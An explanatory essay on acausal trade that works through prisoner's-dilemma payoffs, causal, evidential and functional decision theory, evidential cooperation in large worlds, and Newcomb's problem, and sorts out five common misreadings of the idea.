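# Common misconceptions about acausal trade

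## What acausal trade is, with an example in numbers

Acausal trade is a proposed form of cooperation between two agents who have no causal contact, so neither can send the other a message, pay it, punish it or affect it in any other way. Each still does something the other values, at some sacrifice to its own goals, because each expects the other's choice to be linked to its own. An agent is anything that chooses actions to further its goals, such as a person, a civilisation or a computer program. The two agents might be in regions of space too far apart for light to pass between them, or in sealed rooms in the same building.

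The word "trade" can mislead, since nothing changes hands. Suppose A wants gardens to exist, no matter where, but lives on stony ground. B wants statues to exist but lives on rich soil. If A carves statues that B will never see, and B plants gardens that A will never see, the world has more of both than if each had worked on its own project. The puzzle is why either would do this when each could keep its effort for itself and still hope that the other was generous.

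The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Acausal trade* calls it "a speculative form of cooperation", and the word "speculative" is fair. Neither party could ever confirm that the other had done its part. Whether the exchange makes sense at all depends on an unsettled dispute about rational choice. Even someone who takes the favourable side has to guess whether a suitable partner exists and how closely its choices track their own, so the reasoning below could be valid and still never apply to anyone. A commenter on *Who's afraid of acausal trades*, a sympathetic 2026 introduction on the forum LessWrong, objects that the possible partners outnumber the atoms in the visible universe, too many for even a superintelligence to model one by one.

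### The prisoner's dilemma

The idea grew out of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Two players who cannot communicate each choose, once, whether to cooperate or defect. In the version in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985), each player gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, getting $5 instead of $3 if the other cooperates and $1 instead of $0 if the other defects. But if both defect for this reason, each gets $1 when they could have had $3. In everyday life, people avoid this outcome through reputation, repeated dealings or an enforceable contract. Players who meet only once, or never meet, have none of these.

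Hofstadter proposed a different solution, which he called superrationality. If reasoning alone settles the right move, then two good reasoners who face the same problem will reach the same answer, just as two children who separately divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. Either everyone cooperates or everyone defects, and everyone prefers the first. Superrational players know this about themselves and each other, so they cooperate. Hofstadter tried the idea on twenty friends, each of whom had to send in a single move to play against the other nineteen. If everyone had cooperated, each would have earned $57, and if everyone had defected, $19. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while six cooperated and earned $15 each. Hofstadter had expected a majority to cooperate, and complained that some of those who did had the wrong reasons. Bright people given the same puzzle do not all reason the same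 way, so anyone who appeals to superrationality has to show that the agents in question do.

### How three theories of choice treat the other player

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects. If two isolated players think exactly alike, one player's cooperation is good evidence that the other cooperates too, but it does not cause the other to cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls cooperation in this case "auspicious but not efficacious", and the theory therefore recommends defection.

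Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about the world. Learning that one has cooperated with a like-minded player is good news, because it means the other player has probably cooperated too. An agent following EDT should cooperate when this evidence is strong enough to outweigh what the agent gives up by cooperating.

Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent treats its decision as the output of a procedure and chooses the best output, given that every instance or accurate prediction of that procedure will match it. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which is closely related, the agent chooses a whole policy, the one that would have looked best before it learned which situation it was in. Under either theory, an agent should cooperate with a copy of itself.

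*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares these lines of thought in a game between psychological twins. Each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Twins who follow CDT each notice that defecting adds $1,000 whatever the other does, so both defect and get $1,000. Twins who follow FDT each see that their shared reasoning will lead both to the same choice, so they cooperate and get $1,000,000 each. Defenders of CDT accept these figures but deny that they show the defecting twins were irrational. The question is still debated, and *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) presents a new case for the CDT answer in the prisoner's dilemma.

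### Give or withhold

Acausal trade is a prisoner's dilemma in which the players have different goals, have no contact, and may not be certain that another player exists.

Agents A and B never meet. Each can either give or withhold. Giving uses up 1 unit of what the giver values and produces 3 units of what the other agent values. Withholding changes nothing for either agent.

| | B gives | B withholds |
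|---|---|---|
| **A gives** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −1, B gets 3 |
| **A withholds** | A gets 3, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

A gives up planting one garden to carve three statues for B, and B gives up carving one statue to plant three gardens for A. A's payoffs are in gardens and B's are in statues, so neither agent has to convert one into the other to decide whether the trade benefits it.

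Now take A's side. Let p be the chance, by A's lights, that B exists. If B does exist, its choice may be more or less likely to favour A depending on what A does. Write g for the chance that B gives if A gives, and w for the chance that B gives if A withholds. The link between their choices, d, is the difference:

d = g − w

If A gives, it pays 1 for certain and receives 3 with probability p × g, so it expects 3pg − 1. If A withholds, it pays nothing and receives 3 with probability p × w, so it expects 3pw. Subtract the second from the first and what remains is 3p(g − w) − 1, or 3pd − 1. A therefore gains by giving when

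3pd > 1

(The sum assumes that A's choice is no evidence about whether B exists, only about what B does if it exists.)

Suppose first that A is sure B exists, so p = 1. A then does better by giving only if the link, d, exceeds one third. Say B gives with probability 0.8 if A gives and 0.3 if A withholds, so d is 0.5. A expects 1.4 from giving and 0.9 from withholding, so it gives.

Now suppose A thinks there is only a 50% chance that B exists, so p = 0.5. The link, d, must then exceed two thirds. The earlier chances of 0.8 and 0.3 are no longer enough, because A expects 0.2 from giving and 0.45 from withholding. With chances of 0.9 and 0.1, d rises to 0.8 and giving is better again, with an expected value of 0.35 against 0.15 for withholding. The less likely A thinks B is to exist, the stronger the link must be. But d cannot be more than 1, so no link is strong enough once p falls to one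 third.

B's generosity alone gives A no reason to give. Suppose B certainly exists and gives with probability 0.95 if A gives and 0.9 if A withholds. A then expects 1.85 from giving and 2.7 from withholding, so it should keep its resources. Another commenter under *Who's afraid of acausal trades* objects that if the distant party will donate anyway, because it merely expects me to do my part, I have no reason to do it. The example supports this objection. For A to have a reason to give, B's choice has to depend, in some sense, on what A actually does, and the dependence has to be strong for d to be large.

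CDT rejects dependence of that kind. A's act has no effect on B, so an agent following CDT uses one number for the chance that B gives, say q, in both halves of the sum. Giving is worth 3pq − 1 and withholding is worth 3pq. Giving loses by exactly 1, whatever p and q may be. In the terms of the example, CDT sets d to zero, and 3p × 0 is never greater than 1. This holds even if B is a perfect copy of A. An agent following EDT fills in g and w with ordinary conditional probabilities, so any evidence that its choice carries about B's counts towards d. An agent following FDT is more selective. It counts the part of the correlation that comes from B running the same decision procedure, or predicting it, and ignores any part that is mere statistical coincidence. Two people could thus accept every figure in the table and still disagree about d. (The division between theories is not perfectly clean: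 Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, notes that some variants of CDT also recommend cooperating with an identical agent.)

### How strong the link has to be

The condition is older than the term acausal trade. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, the philosopher David Lewis (1979) described two separated prisoners. Each may take a thousand dollars, and each receives a million if the other declines the thousand. This is the give-or-withhold game with larger stakes, with declining as the equivalent of giving. Lewis asked how reliably one prisoner's choice must predict the other's before evidential reasoning favours declining. He measured reliability as the average of two probabilities, the chance that the prisoners match if one declines and the chance that they match if one takes the money. This average must exceed (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio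 of the smaller sum to the larger.

This is the same test stated differently. The chance of a match if I give is g, the chance of a match if I withhold is 1 − w, and their average is (1 + d)/2. Lewis's average therefore exceeds (1 + r)/2 exactly when d exceeds r. With a thousand against a million, r is 0.001, and a reliability of 0.5005 is enough, barely better than a coin toss. With 1 against 3, r is one third and the reliability must exceed two thirds. A weak link can be enough when I give up little and the benefit is huge, which is why proponents take seriously partners who resemble them only slightly. Lewis disagreed and thought it rational to take the thousand however alike the two prisoners might be.

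A claim that two agents are "80% similar" does not determine d. This ambiguity came up when Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine language models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and told each model how similar it was to its opponent, on a scale from 0 to 100%. Six of the nine always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level and tended to reason in line with CDT, treating the other player's decision as separate and beyond its control. Some of the models that did respond to the score interpreted it as the chance that the other player would make the same move, so they had to assume what that player would do the rest of the time. If the other player defects in those cases, a score of 80% means that it cooperates with probability 0.8 when I cooperate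 and never when I defect, so d is 0.8. If it instead does the opposite of what I do, the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, so d is 0.6.

Kundu and colleagues also formalized the first reading. In their equilibrium concept, a player who considers switching strategy assumes that a similar player makes the same switch with probability b and otherwise keeps its current strategy. For A and B with p = 1, two agents who both withhold have reason to switch to giving once b rises above one third, and two agents who both give have reason to stop once b drops below one third, the same threshold as in the simple sum. The experiment measured how models react to a number in a prompt, and two of them, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, reacted even when the number was random noise, so it supports acausal trade less than it may seem to.

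### What an exchange needs

The table can describe a real pair of agents only if each cares about outcomes it will never observe. A's 3 is the value it places on there being more gardens somewhere. If A cares only about gardens it can walk in, the 3 becomes 0, and A loses by giving at any value of d. People show this kind of concern when they give to charities in countries they will never visit or write wills that benefit people not yet born. Agents who care only about their own experience don't meet the requirement, and most people meet it only in part, because some of what they care about is their own experience.

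Each agent must also be able to produce something the other values, and to do so at a good rate. If an agent gave up 1 to produce only 1 for the other, the condition would be pd > 1, which no link can satisfy. A favourable rate can come from circumstances, as with the stony ground and the rich soil, or from diminishing returns. The hundredth garden in one place adds little, but the first statue there adds a great deal to what B cares about. Treutlein includes diminishing returns in a formal model of evidential cooperation in large worlds, a proposal for cooperation with many distant agents at once, and finds that trade disappears when an agent is certain that all the others share its values. Exact copies with identical goals can still coordinate, but they have nothing to exchange, so the ideal partner for A is an agent that thinks like A but wants something else.

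Finally, the two agents' choices must be linked, either because they reason alike or because each acts on a prediction of the other. B makes the same calculation as A, with its own estimates of d and of the chance that A exists, and gives only if its figures pass the test. If A knows that B follows CDT and will withhold whatever A does, then g and w are both zero, so d is zero and A should withhold too, even if A follows EDT or FDT.

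Armstrong's *Acausal trade*, a series of posts from 2017, starts from much the same picture. Agents in separate rooms will never meet and may not know whether the others exist, but each can sacrifice some of its own goal to advance another's. This set-up does not include time running backwards, parallel universes or threats, though all three appear in descriptions of acausal trade.

### Five misreadings

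An account of acausal trade can go wrong in five ways, and a reader can check for each of them.

1. It may describe backward causation, as if A's act reached into the past or across space to change B's, when the claim is only that the two choices are linked.
2. It may require mutual simulation, with each agent running the other's reasoning step by step, when similarity or a less detailed prediction can also supply the link.
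3. It may present acausal trade as a theory about the multiverse, when two sealed rooms would serve as well as two universes.
4. It may picture literal bargaining, with offers and counter-offers, when the agents have no channel for either and each must work out the terms alone.
5. It may equate acausal trade with blackmail, when an exchange is meant to leave both agents better off than if neither had taken the other into account.

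## Identifying the mechanism and the strength of the claim

Writers may use the term "acausal trade" for different mechanisms. One may mean strangers who reach the same decision because they think alike, while another may mean strangers who each predict what the other will do. Their claims may also differ in strength, from "this idea makes sense" to "people should change what they work on". A reader needs to know both the mechanism and the strength of the claim before looking for any of the five misreadings.

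### Kindness, correlation and reciprocity

In 2022 the researcher Paul Christiano used a story about a wormhole to separate the possible reasons for cooperating. Two civilisations see each other through the wormhole and will never meet again. Each picks one person to play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. A player who cooperates takes on a 1% risk of death, while one who defects imposes a 2% risk on the other player. Defecting is safer for each player whatever the other does, but each faces a 2% risk if both defect and only a 1% risk if both cooperate.

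One reason to cooperate anyway is kindness. Let K be the value I place on the other player's survival, as a fraction of the value I place on mine. Cooperating spares the other player a 2% risk, which is worth 2% × K to me, but exposes me to a 1% risk. Kindness alone is enough to justify cooperating if K exceeds 0.5.

Another reason is correlation, since two people taken out of everyday life to decide how to treat an alien may think alike. Let C be the part of d, the link between our choices, that comes from our thinking alike. My cooperation is then evidence that my own risk is lower by 2% × C.

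The last reason is reciprocity. The other player may have a policy of cooperating only with people it expects to cooperate. Christiano compares this to an ordinary sale, in which I offer you a toaster for a dollar because I believe you will pay if I have that policy and not otherwise. At the wormhole, each side must predict the other's policy. Let R be the part of d that arises because the other player predicts my choice and acts on the prediction.

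The three add up, so cooperation pays when

K + C + R > 0.5

Since C and R together make up d, the rule becomes 2d > 1 when K is zero. This is the give-or-withhold test with a benefit of 2 instead of 3 and certainty that the other player exists. Kindness is not part of d, and it gives me a reason to help even someone who will never help me, so an account that relies on kindness alone describes charity.

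A player with K at 0.1, C at 0.15 and R at 0.3 should cooperate because the total is 0.55, though no single reason would have been enough. The rule favors cooperation slightly too much, because it leaves out a kind player's concern about the 1% risk that the other player takes on by cooperating. With K at 0.3 and d at 0.22, the total is 0.52, but including this concern lowers it to about 0.49, so the player should defect.

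### Whether the agents must be copies

Acausal trade can work between players who are not copies or near-copies, though some descriptions give the opposite impression. A player with an alien psychology and alien goals can still predict my choice and act on the prediction. Suppose it cooperates exactly when it predicts that I will, and its predictions are right 80% of the time whichever I choose. It then cooperates with probability 0.8 if I cooperate and 0.2 if I defect, so reciprocity (R) is 0.6 and I should cooperate. At 70% accuracy R is 0.4, which is too low by itself to justify cooperating. As LessWrong's wiki entry *Acausal trade* describes it, such trade requires neither similar minds nor similar goals.

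Correlation does not require exact copies either. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), Oesterheld imagines near-copies who differ in a childhood memory, in their skill at basketball or in the font of the letter that explains the game. These differences barely affect how they reason about the game, so their decisions remain strongly correlated. The correlation weakens as the differences increase, but Lewis's prisoners needed only a weak one.

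The misreading is partly right because nobody knows how strong the link between very different agents could be. Christiano thinks that C is probably above zero at the wormhole but may be extremely small. Someone who has watched other people play such games already knows much of what they could learn from their own choice. R also requires much better prediction of strangers than humans can manage today. A commenter disagreed, saying they were good at predicting which friends would defect in similar situations. But friends know each other's history and can ask each other how they reason, unlike the players at the wormhole.

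Buhler (2025), in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, is even more doubtful. Suppose Alice, after lunch, plays a prisoner's dilemma against her before-lunch self and against a stranger from a distant part of the universe who also accepts superrationality. Buhler thinks Alice's decision is more likely to be linked to her earlier self's than to the stranger's, but that a change of mood, or hearing the same fact from a different person, could break even that link. If this is right, most of the partners anyone has may be near-copies, even though the definition of acausal trade does not require them to be.

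### Whether reciprocity is a kind of correlation

Another commenter could not see a principled difference between the two mechanisms. Predictions are one of many things that can align two agents' choices, and it is hard to say where prediction begins. People may have inherited a tendency to be kind because their ancestors kept meeting kind people, and in a sense that tendency is a prediction about others.

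Christiano replied that "similarity" would have been a better name for the first mechanism. Alice and Bob may be linked because similar processes produced their choices, or because Alice has a model of Bob and is more likely to cooperate if Bob cooperates. Christiano considers these the two most important sources of a link, and thinks there may be others.

The objection is right that C and R both count towards d and that an agent following EDT needs only the total. But C and R respond differently to changes in the situation. If the other player gets better at predicting me, R can rise while C stays the same. R is zero if the other player never thinks about me, though C may still be large. So an argument that two agents think alike doesn't show that either can predict the other, and readers should check that a writer's evidence supports the mechanism being relied on.

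### Evidential cooperation in large worlds

This distinction underlies a disagreement over names. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) works through correlation alone. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a collection of answers to common objections, answers "Typically, no" to the question of whether ECL is the same thing as acausal trade. In that collection, acausal trade usually means that one agent does something for another on condition that the other does something in return, often with each trying to simulate the other.

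Oesterheld, whose paper set out ECL under the name multiverse-wide superrationality, also separates the mechanisms, but adds that superrationality "may be seen as a special case of acausal trade". In a comment on the FAQ, Ngo preferred to classify acausal trade as a special case of superrationality. Nguyen replied for the other side and admitted to being "really confused" about how the two are related. The broad definition requires only a link, from any source, so both mechanisms qualify. Writers who deny that ECL is acausal trade are normally using the narrow sense, in which only reciprocity counts.

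The two differ in whom an agent should help. Under reciprocity, I help the agent who helps me. ECL does not require the agent I help to help me back. Suppose Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's is evidence about Charlie's, and Charlie's is evidence about Alice's. The FAQ tentatively recommends that Alice help Charlie. If she follows the rule "help the agent whose choice is evidence about mine", that is evidence that Bob follows it too and so helps her. According to Nguyen, if my choice were somehow evidence about whether a rock would fall, I could in principle practise ECL with the rock, but I probably could not make a deal with it.

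Ngo doubted that the mechanisms remain distinct in practice. Suppose X and I are alike except that I practise ECL and X does not. My decision to cooperate then comes from the one trait we do not share, so it is little evidence about what X will do. An agent practising ECL has to check that its decision is still evidence about others' decisions after it has reasoned about that connection, and this begins to resemble the mutual prediction found in reciprocity. Oesterheld accepts the underlying point that if I act only for a certain reason, my act is no evidence about agents who do not care about that reason, so there is no use in practising superrationality towards people who laugh at it.

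Christiano described ECL as correlation combined with kindness. This puzzled some readers, since an agent that wanted only paperclips could take part too. Christiano agreed that the real requirement is to care about what happens far away, even if the agent cares only about paperclips there.

The combination changes the sum. When my choice is evidence about a very large number of players, the cost of cooperating falls on everyone who cooperates along with me, and the benefit falls on whoever they are playing against. K and C now vary from player to player. Writing E[ ] for the average over all players, cooperation pays when

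2% × E[C] × E[K] > 1% × E[C × K]

If I care no more about the players whose choices track mine than about the rest, E[C × K] equals E[C] × E[K], and cooperating gains me twice as much as I give up. If I care more than twice as much about them as about the average player, I give up more than I gain. So ECL needs many distant agents who reason as I do, and enough of them must have values different from mine.

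### Which decision theories support it

EDT can support acausal trade, though *Acausal trade* could lead a reader to think that only UDT and its variants do, because it describes the idea as a special case of UDT or of a variant such as FDT. Oesterheld notes that superrationality works in most non-causal theories and takes no side between them. Updatelessness, which gives UDT its name, can also be added to EDT and tends to strengthen the case for cooperating. FDT's support may be less certain than that of UDT or EDT. FDT has no clear formal account of the link between agents who are merely similar, and the FAQ cites an argument by Kollin that it might not recommend cooperation as broad as ECL requires.

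CDT sets d to zero, but an agent following it might still take part in acausal trade in a few situations. Oesterheld describes a player who learns that tomorrow it will play against nineteen copies of itself, which do not exist yet. Each player who cooperates adds $2,000 to everyone else's winnings, and each player who defects adds $5,000 to its own. If all twenty cooperate, each gets $38,000, and if all defect, each gets $5,000. Under CDT, the player should commit itself today to cooperating, by self-hypnosis if necessary, because the commitment will cause the copies to cooperate only if it is made before they exist.

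This method cannot work with a distant civilisation, because a commitment made here does not affect the minds there. It could apply more widely if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct. The universe would then constantly split into branches containing near-copies of the committed agent, and Oesterheld concludes that a weaker version of ECL would apply even under CDT.

An agent following CDT might also suspect that it is a simulation the other party is running to decide what to do. Its choice would then causally affect the other party's decision. This gives it a reason to cooperate only if, as a simulation, it cares about what the original agent receives.

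Finally, someone who thinks CDT is probably right may still hedge by acting on EDT. The FAQ describes a case for this called the evidentialist's wager. The argument is that if EDT is right, my choice bears on a great many correlated agents, so far more is at stake than if CDT is right, and even a small credence in EDT should decide what I do. This gives no reason to an agent that is certain of CDT.

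### Four claims of different strength

A writer may claim that acausal trade is coherent, that it is rational for suitably linked agents under some decision theories, that it is common among advanced agents, or that people should act on it now. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the next.

The best evidence for coherence is formal work. Treutlein models ECL as a bargaining problem in which agents are uncertain about one another's values and circumstances, and uses the model to look for difficulties as well as gains. This shows that one can state the assumptions precisely and work out what follows from them, but not that any real agents satisfy them.

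The claim about rationality holds only under some theories of choice, and CDT is not one of them. Oesterheld, who argues against CDT, cites a survey of philosophers on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a reliable predictor that is roughly equivalent to a prisoner's dilemma against a copy. About 30% gave the answer that CDT recommends and about 20% gave the opposite answer. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to side with CDT. No experiment can settle the matter, because if I cooperate with my copy and we both do well, a defender of CDT will reply that the copy would have cooperated anyway and that I should have defected.

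Some writers treat such trade as normal among advanced agents. *Acausal trade* calls it one of the tricks a superintelligence would tend to use. Critch (2023), in *Acausal normalcy*, writes of an "acausal economy" and suggests that a civilisation should work out what this economy as a whole would value and produce that, so that many others reward the civilisation. In the short imagined dialogue *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, anyone who simulated our world for entertainment would sell what they learned to acausal traders. *Who's afraid of acausal trades* argues more conditionally that if most future minds are digital, many will be copies or close variants of one another, and a copy is an easy partner to predict. All of this is conjecture about agents that nobody has observed, and it assumes that they exist, accept a suitable decision theory and can find terms worth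 trading on.

Claims that people should act now are almost always about ECL. Oesterheld proposes that humans should reason superrationally, but notes that discussions of acausal trade through mutual modelling usually concern only superintelligent AI. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (2024) concludes that it may be important to make advanced AI systems cooperative towards other value systems, whether or not they share human goals.

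Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) also recommends encouraging ECL, as a way to fund goods that many agents value a little. An agent that spends a dollar on such a good gets evidence that all the agents correlated with it do the same. The gain depends on how many correlated agents share its widely held values, compared with how many share its private ones. If the agent values the shared good a thousandth as much as the private one, it gains from funding the shared good only if the first group is more than a thousand times as large as the second. The co-authors disagree about how strongly decision procedures correlate with private values, and so about the size of the gain.

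Someone can accept the theory and still reject the advice. Buhler fully accepts that humans should practise ECL in theory, but argues that they should carry on as before because they cannot find out what their correlated partners value. (Buhler wrote this in 2023 and published it with a warning that it might no longer represent the author's views.) *Who's afraid of acausal trades* describes research on the subject as fascinating, like cosmology, but less urgent than AI safety. Christiano offered the wormhole analysis as a rough best guess and warned of a good chance that the basic picture is "completely wrong". The analysis had only a minor effect on Christiano's own attitudes to some odd philosophical questions.

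### Estimates of practical importance

The few published numbers all concern ECL and are little more than guesses. The FAQ reports one from a conversation with Oesterheld, who thought that acting on ECL was about as good for Oesterheld's own values as ignoring it and having 1.5 to 5 times the resources. In this comparison, the extra resources also go to agents who share Oesterheld's values and whose choices are strongly linked to Oesterheld's.

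Christiano guessed that learning what ECL recommends, how seriously to take it and whether anyone could put it into practice would be worth 5 to 10% as much as learning everything relevant to alignment. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Christiano later thought that two of the figures behind this guess were too low.

In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* (2023), Finnveden estimated that an agent should value benefits to a random distant civilisation 1.5 to 10 times as much once it takes ECL into account. This multiplier does not measure how valuable those benefits were to begin with, so it cannot be compared with Oesterheld's range, although the two look alike.

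Finnveden's calculation needs two inputs. One is f, the average overlap between our values and those of another civilisation, from 0 for none to 1 for complete agreement. The other is the ratio b/a, where a is the average link between our choices and those of civilisations, weighted by how far they share our values, and b is the same average weighted by how far they do not. ECL then multiplies the value of helping a random civilisation by

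1 + (b/a) × (1 − f)/f

Finnveden put f at about 18% and b/a at one third, which gives a factor of roughly 2.5. Finnveden guessed that more thought would lead to a factor between 1.5 and 10, but called the inputs "terrible" and advised readers not to take them too seriously.

The ratio b/a matters most, and it raises the same issue as Christiano's comparison of E[C × K] with E[C] × E[K]. If our choices are as correlated with those of civilisations that don't share our values as with those of civilisations that do, b/a is 1 and Finnveden's factor rises to about 5.6. If b/a were 0.03, the factor would be about 1.14, and ECL would hardly change what anyone should do. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values, which would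 make b/a small. DiGiovanni doubts that ECL should guide humans or early AI systems, and probably has the same doubt about advanced superintelligences.

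## Checking for backward causation

An account of acausal trade makes the mistake of backward causation if B's behaviour changes as a result of what A does. In such an account, B was going to withhold but gives because A decides to carve statues. Proponents of acausal trade claim only that some earlier fact, such as a shared way of reasoning, explains both choices and makes each choice evidence about the other.

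The misconception comes partly from proponents' own wording. Writers on ECL say I have "acausal influence" over a near-copy that is more likely to cooperate when I do, although "influence" normally means a causal effect. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith goes further and argues that we can "control" events we have no causal contact with, including past ones. Carlsmith's main example is a deterministic computer program with an exact copy far away that receives the same inputs. Whatever the program writes on its whiteboard, the copy writes too, so the program can choose what appears on the distant board by writing it on its own.

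By "control", Carlsmith means that the choice is up to the program and that a fact about the past corresponds to whichever choice it makes. Suppose someone copies the program on Monday, and the original and the copy both choose on Friday. Monday's code and the inputs to come already settle what the program will choose, even if nobody has worked out the answer. If it cooperates on Friday, it was always true that Monday's code would lead to cooperation, so the choice changes nothing about Monday. Agents in a deterministic world still have to decide what to do, even though its future is as settled as its past.

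Nate Soares, one of the originators of FDT, replied to Carlsmith that even this wording misleads. In his description, two people on opposite sides of a room who work out the same simple game do the same calculation and get the same answer. The calculation determines what both do, and neither person controls the other. This description is safer in a summary because readers are unlikely to mistake it for a claim about signals.

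### Evidence without effect

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference between evidence and effect with a coin of unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, that is evidence that the second will too, because the coin may favour heads. But the first toss does not affect the second. Each result is evidence of the coin's bias, which existed before either toss.

A and B can be related in the same way. Suppose they share a style of reasoning, either generous or guarded, and A initially thinks the two are equally likely. A generous reasoner gives with probability 0.9 and a guarded one with probability 0.1. If A gives, the shared style is 90% likely to be generous, so the chance that B gives is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. If A withholds, the style is 90% likely to be guarded, and the chance that B gives is 0.18. The link between their choices, d, is therefore 0.82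 − 0.18, or 0.64, well above the one third that A needs if B certainly exists.

If an outsider tosses a fair coin and forces A to give or withhold accordingly, A's act is no evidence of A's style, so the chance that B gives stays at 0.5 either way, and d is zero. P(B gives | A gives) is the probability that B gives when A itself chooses to give. P(B gives | do(A gives)) is the probability that B gives when A is forced to give, where "do" marks an act that someone sets from outside. An agent following EDT and an agent following CDT agree about every cause in the story but use different probabilities. The EDT agent uses the first kind and expects 1.46 from giving and 0.54 from withholding. The CDT agent uses the second and expects 0.5 from giving and 1.5 from withholding.

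MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, explain how one could estimate each kind of probability. For EDT, an experimenter only needs to watch similar agents face the same decision and record what happens. For CDT, the experimenter would have to assign the acts at random, in a way that nobody predicting the agents could foresee. For A and B, observation would show a strong correlation, while random assignment would show none.

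### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is the standard test case for this disagreement. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor that has been right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box.

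An agent following EDT calculates as follows:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

It therefore takes one box. An agent following CDT uses the same probability, q, that the million is there for both choices. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × q and taking both is worth $1,000 more, so the CDT agent takes both.

No signal travels backward in time. The predictor studies the agent, makes a prediction, fills the opaque box or leaves it empty, and departs before the agent chooses. MacDermott and colleagues draw the problem with an arrow from each cause to its effect. One arrow runs from the agent's predisposition to the choice and another from the predisposition to the prediction, but no arrow connects the choice and the prediction. The $990,000 figure is the amount someone should expect the agent to receive after learning that the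 agent took one box. It does not measure how taking one box affects the money.

The same is true of a trading partner who lives later. Suppose B lives a thousand years after A, in a place that nothing of A's will ever reach, so A's statues do not cause B's gardens. A and B still share a style of reasoning that is older than both of them, so B is 82% likely to give if A gives and 18% likely if A withholds. The figures would be the same if B had lived a thousand years before A. A's choice would then be evidence about something that had already happened, which is as close as acausal trade comes to affecting the past. If B could dig up A's statues and plant gardens in return, the link would be causal and the exchange would be ordinary trade on credit.

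If two agents are too far apart for light to travel between their choices, there is no fact about who chose first, because in relativity observers moving at different speeds can disagree about the order.

### The dominance argument

The strongest objection reads the claim correctly. If A's act changes nothing where B lives, A does better by withholding whether or not B's gardens exist, so withholding dominates giving. By the same argument, one should cheat on an agreed exchange. *Thought experiment 14* (Edmonds 2025) illustrates the point with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the far side of the opaque box is made of glass. A friend standing there, who can see whether the million is inside, would always advise taking both boxes. Likewise, a friend who could see B's land would always advise A to withhold.

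But dominance arguments can go wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a student who reasons that studying is a waste of effort whether they are going to pass the exam or fail it. The student ignores the fact that studying makes passing more likely. A dominance argument is sound only if the possible states of the world are independent of the act. Defenders of CDT require only that the act has no effect on the state, while defenders of EDT also require that it provides no evidence about the state. In Newcomb's problem, the act provides very strong evidence about the state.

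Defenders of EDT point out that people who take one box nearly always leave with $1 million. Causalists, who defend CDT, reply that the predictor gave those people a better pair of options and that each of them still left $1,000 behind. In their view, the problem rewards irrationality even if the predictor is never wrong. They can also agree that, before the predictor looks, it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, while denying that it is rational to take one box afterwards.

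A supporter of acausal trade would need to do more than refute the dominance principle. Spencer and Wells argue in *Why Take Both Boxes?* that the principle is false and offer counterexamples, but they still defend taking both boxes. They appeal instead to a principle that connects rational choice with guidance and with getting the most actual value.

### The twin and the bet on the past

Carlsmith thinks the case of the deterministic twins shows that CDT is wrong. Each twin can send $1,000,000 to the other or keep $1,000. Suppose one of them follows CDT and is 99% sure that its copy will keep the $1,000. It then calculates that sending is worth $10,000 and keeping is worth $11,000. But its copy will make the same choice it does, so it will get $1,000,000 if it sends and $1,000 if it keeps. Carlsmith objects that CDT has the agent compare two amounts it knows it will not get.

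A causalist can answer that the sums compare what each act would bring about, holding fixed whatever the copy is going to do, and were never meant as forecasts. Carlsmith replies that holding this fixed makes no sense with exact copies, because it is impossible for one to send while the other keeps. This reply is weaker for the partners that matter in acausal trade, who want different things and are not exact copies. Carlsmith accepts that the sense of control is strongest when the copy will match anything one does and weakens as the match becomes less complete, but would still count whatever correlation remains.

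The philosopher Arif Ahmed has a case against CDT, "Betting on the Past", that involves only one agent. Let P be the proposition that the past was such as to cause you now to take Bet 2. You must take one of these bets:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet 1** | win $10 | lose $1 |
| **Bet 2** | win $1 | lose $10 |

Bet 1 pays $9 more whether P is true or false, and P seems to be about the past, which you cannot affect. So Ahmed concludes that CDT recommends Bet 1. But if you take Bet 1, P is false and you lose $1, whereas if you take Bet 2 in a deterministic world, P is true and you win $1.

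*Fixing the Past and the Laws* (Schwarz, EDC, ch. 5) answers that the wording is misleading. P amounts to little more than the claim that you will take Bet 2, and not by chance. You can make P false by taking Bet 1, so P is within your control and CDT recommends Bet 2 after all. The way the bet is settled can also be misleading. If the bookmaker decides the winner by watching which bet you take, the payoff depends on your act, not on the distant past.

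Ahmed also has a more careful version, in which the proposition concerns the state of the world 10,000 years ago. Schwarz thinks this version looks just like Newcomb's problem and is inclined to give the causalist answer.

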